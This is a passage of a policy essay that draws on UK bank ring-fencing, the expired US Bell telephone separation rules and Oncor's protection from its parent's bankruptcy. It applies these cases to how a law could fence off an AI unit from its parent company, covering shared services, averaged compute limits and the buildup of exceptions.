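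The savings look small. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) put them at £28 million to £170 million a year, or 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses. The banks supplied no figures, so the PRA took the Treasury's 2013 forecast of operating costs, which is £560 million to £1.7 billion in today's money, and assumed that the shared-services rules account for 5 to 10 per cent of it. More recent figures from the Skeoch review point to the lower end of the range. The estimate also leaves out what the banks would spend on reorganising again.

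The PRA accepts that ring-fenced banks would depend more on the rest of their groups, and that the contracts might fail in very unlikely circumstances. It judges this risk small but does not quantify it. Thanassoulis and Erten, however, argue in the Warwick Business School article that sharing services can only make it harder to split up a group in a crisis. They also point out that Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse and decided not to use it when the bank failed in 2023. The law firm Linklaters (2026) welcomed the proposal as the most significant change to the banks' operations since ring-fencing took effect, and noted that the PRA can make the change without new legislation.

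The consultation closed on 14 October 2026. The PRA intends to settle the rules in 2027, so Chapter 9 is still in force.

### Outgrown or forgotten

One reading of this history is that Britain built strict ring-fences in a hurry and is now replacing parts of them with something cheaper. If contracts and regular tests can keep a bank's computers running, it doesn't matter much who owns them. An AI unit could then stay in its parent's data centres and avoid most of the cost of separation, provided someone had checked that the parent couldn't cut it off.

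The less flattering explanation is that people forget why they built the fence. The government began its review in 2025, 17 years after the financial crisis, and says the changes are meant to promote economic growth. No ring-fenced group has failed since 2019, so banks can show what the fence costs them, but nobody can cite a case where it saved a bank. The lack of failures may mean that the fence works or that nobody has needed it.

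The evidence fits a mixture of the two. The government kept the financial separation and is giving up the operational one, for which it has a substitute. If it had simply forgotten the crisis, it would probably have let the banks move their deposits around. But the PRA proposes to remove the old protection before the substitute has been tested by the failure of a large British bank.

The substitute would also leave an AI unit exposed to its parent's actions. Chapter 9 protects a bank's supplies against both the actions and the financial troubles of another group company, but the continuity rule that the PRA considers substantially similar covers only financial troubles and resolution. The difference hardly matters to a bank worried about a bankrupt affiliate, but it would matter a great deal to an AI unit whose parent was solvent, hostile and looking for a reason to switch off its computers.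 An AI law could borrow the newer British approach, but it would have to restore the protection against a parent's actions.

No country has continuity rules for AI units, so nothing can replace the walls yet. It would be safer to build the walls first and remove each one after the unit has shown, in a realistic exercise, that it can manage without that wall.

### The telephone rules that expired

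Section 272 required the Bell telephone companies to keep their long-distance business in a separate affiliate, but Congress put a time limit on the requirement. It expired three years after a company received permission to sell long-distance calls in a state, unless the Federal Communications Commission extended it. The FCC gave the first permission in December 1999, to Bell Atlantic in New York, and the last in December 2003. It never extended the requirement, which no longer applied in any state by the end of 2006.

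The FCC had weakened the rules before then. In 2004 it let the telephone companies and their affiliates share the staff who install, run and repair networks, because it thought separate crews cost more than the protection was worth. In 2007 it adopted lighter rules, mainly on prices and equal treatment, for companies that moved their long-distance business back in-house.

This was not simply neglect, because by then many people were buying local and long-distance calls together or using a mobile phone for both. But the Bell companies had also changed the market themselves by buying the two biggest long-distance rivals that section 272 had been protecting. SBC bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI in early 2006.

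An automatic end date helps companies that want the fence gone, because they can simply wait for it to expire unless the regulator acts to keep it. Three years would be an especially bad choice for AI, since the models by then would probably be far more capable than the ones the law was written for. A law could instead require a review every few years and keep the fence in place until Parliament or Congress voted to remove it.

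### Why Oncor's fence held

Oncor runs the power lines for much of northern Texas, including Dallas. In 2007 a group of private equity investors led by KKR and TPG bought its parent, TXU, for about $45 billion, most of it borrowed, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. They were betting that natural gas would stay expensive, because high gas prices raised the price of the electricity from TXU's coal and nuclear plants. Shale drilling then made gas cheap. In April 2014 the parent filed for bankruptcy with more than $40 billion of debt. Oncor stayed out of bankruptcy, continued to deliver power, paid its own lenders and kept its investment-grade credit rating.

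The buyers had agreed to fence Oncor off while seeking support in Texas for the purchase. Oncor didn't guarantee the parent's debts or pledge its power lines as security for them, and a separate holding company stood between Oncor and the parent. Most of Oncor's directors were independent. They could stop dividends if Oncor needed the money, and the parent couldn't put Oncor into bankruptcy without their consent. In 2008 Oncor also sold just under 20 per cent of itself to outside investors, including a Canadian pension fund and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

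Keeping Oncor's debts separate from its parent's was probably indispensable, because no board could have kept Oncor out of bankruptcy court if it had guaranteed even part of the parent's borrowing. The outside investors may have mattered nearly as much. Independent directors had a duty to object if the parent took Oncor's money for itself, but the investors had paid more than $1 billion for their stake and would lose money if nobody objected.

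The regulator also defended the fence when others wanted to weaken it. The parent's creditors needed to sell its 80 per cent of Oncor, and in 2017 the Texas utility commission turned down a bid from the energy company NextEra, which wanted more control over the board and dividends than the fence allowed. Sempra, a Californian utility group, bought the stake in 2018 for about $9.5 billion after promising to keep the fence. The fence was built for the previous owner but has stayed in place under Sempra.

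It is hard to tell from one bankruptcy how much each feature contributed. Oncor was also easy to fence because it had its own lines and repair crews, and regulators set the prices that paid for them. The parent's creditors had no use for its engineers and wanted a healthy company to sell. An AI unit would have none of these advantages at first, though it could copy the debt rules, the board and the outside shareholders within a year or so. The outside shareholders might be the most valuable of the three. A pension fund that owned a fifth of Google DeepMind, for example, would have its own reasons to question why the parent was getting the model weights for free.

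### What an AI fence would have to withstand

Oncor's business hardly changed between 2007 and 2014. Google, by contrast, has reorganised its AI work every year since 2023, and xAI has changed its owner, legal form and name since the start of 2026. After each change, a regulator would have to decide again who and what belonged inside the fence. The PRA has processed only four requests to modify its shared-services rules in three years. An AI regulator might get that many in a month, and a small regulator with a heavy workload tends to approve requests.

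Growth would also soon make fixed limits on computing out of date. Percentage limits keep up better, but averaging them over a long period could let the parent use far more than its share for months. The Treasury plans to measure its 10 per cent allowance as an average over 36 months, which suits a bank whose loans change slowly. Suppose an AI law let the parent use 10 per cent of the unit's chips on the same basis. If the fleet stayed the same size, the parent could take every chip for three months, use none for the other 33, and average only about 8 per cent. Three months may be long enough for the parent to train its own model.

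The parent's constant incentive to seek exceptions would be the hardest pressure to withstand. Sharing a security team, a code library or a few engineers on loan would save money. Each request would be reasonable, and the parent could say exactly how much it would save, while the regulator could only reply that the exception might matter in an emergency that might never happen. The PRA's own analysis likewise gives a figure for the savings but none for the added risk. After twenty such exceptions, the unit might still have its own board and name but be unable to run for a week without its parent.

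A law could make it harder for exceptions to accumulate. Each exception could expire after a year unless the parent applied again, and the regulator could publish the full list, leaving out only security details. Before renewing any exception, the regulator could make the unit work for a week with all the shared services switched off at once, since a hostile parent would withdraw them together.
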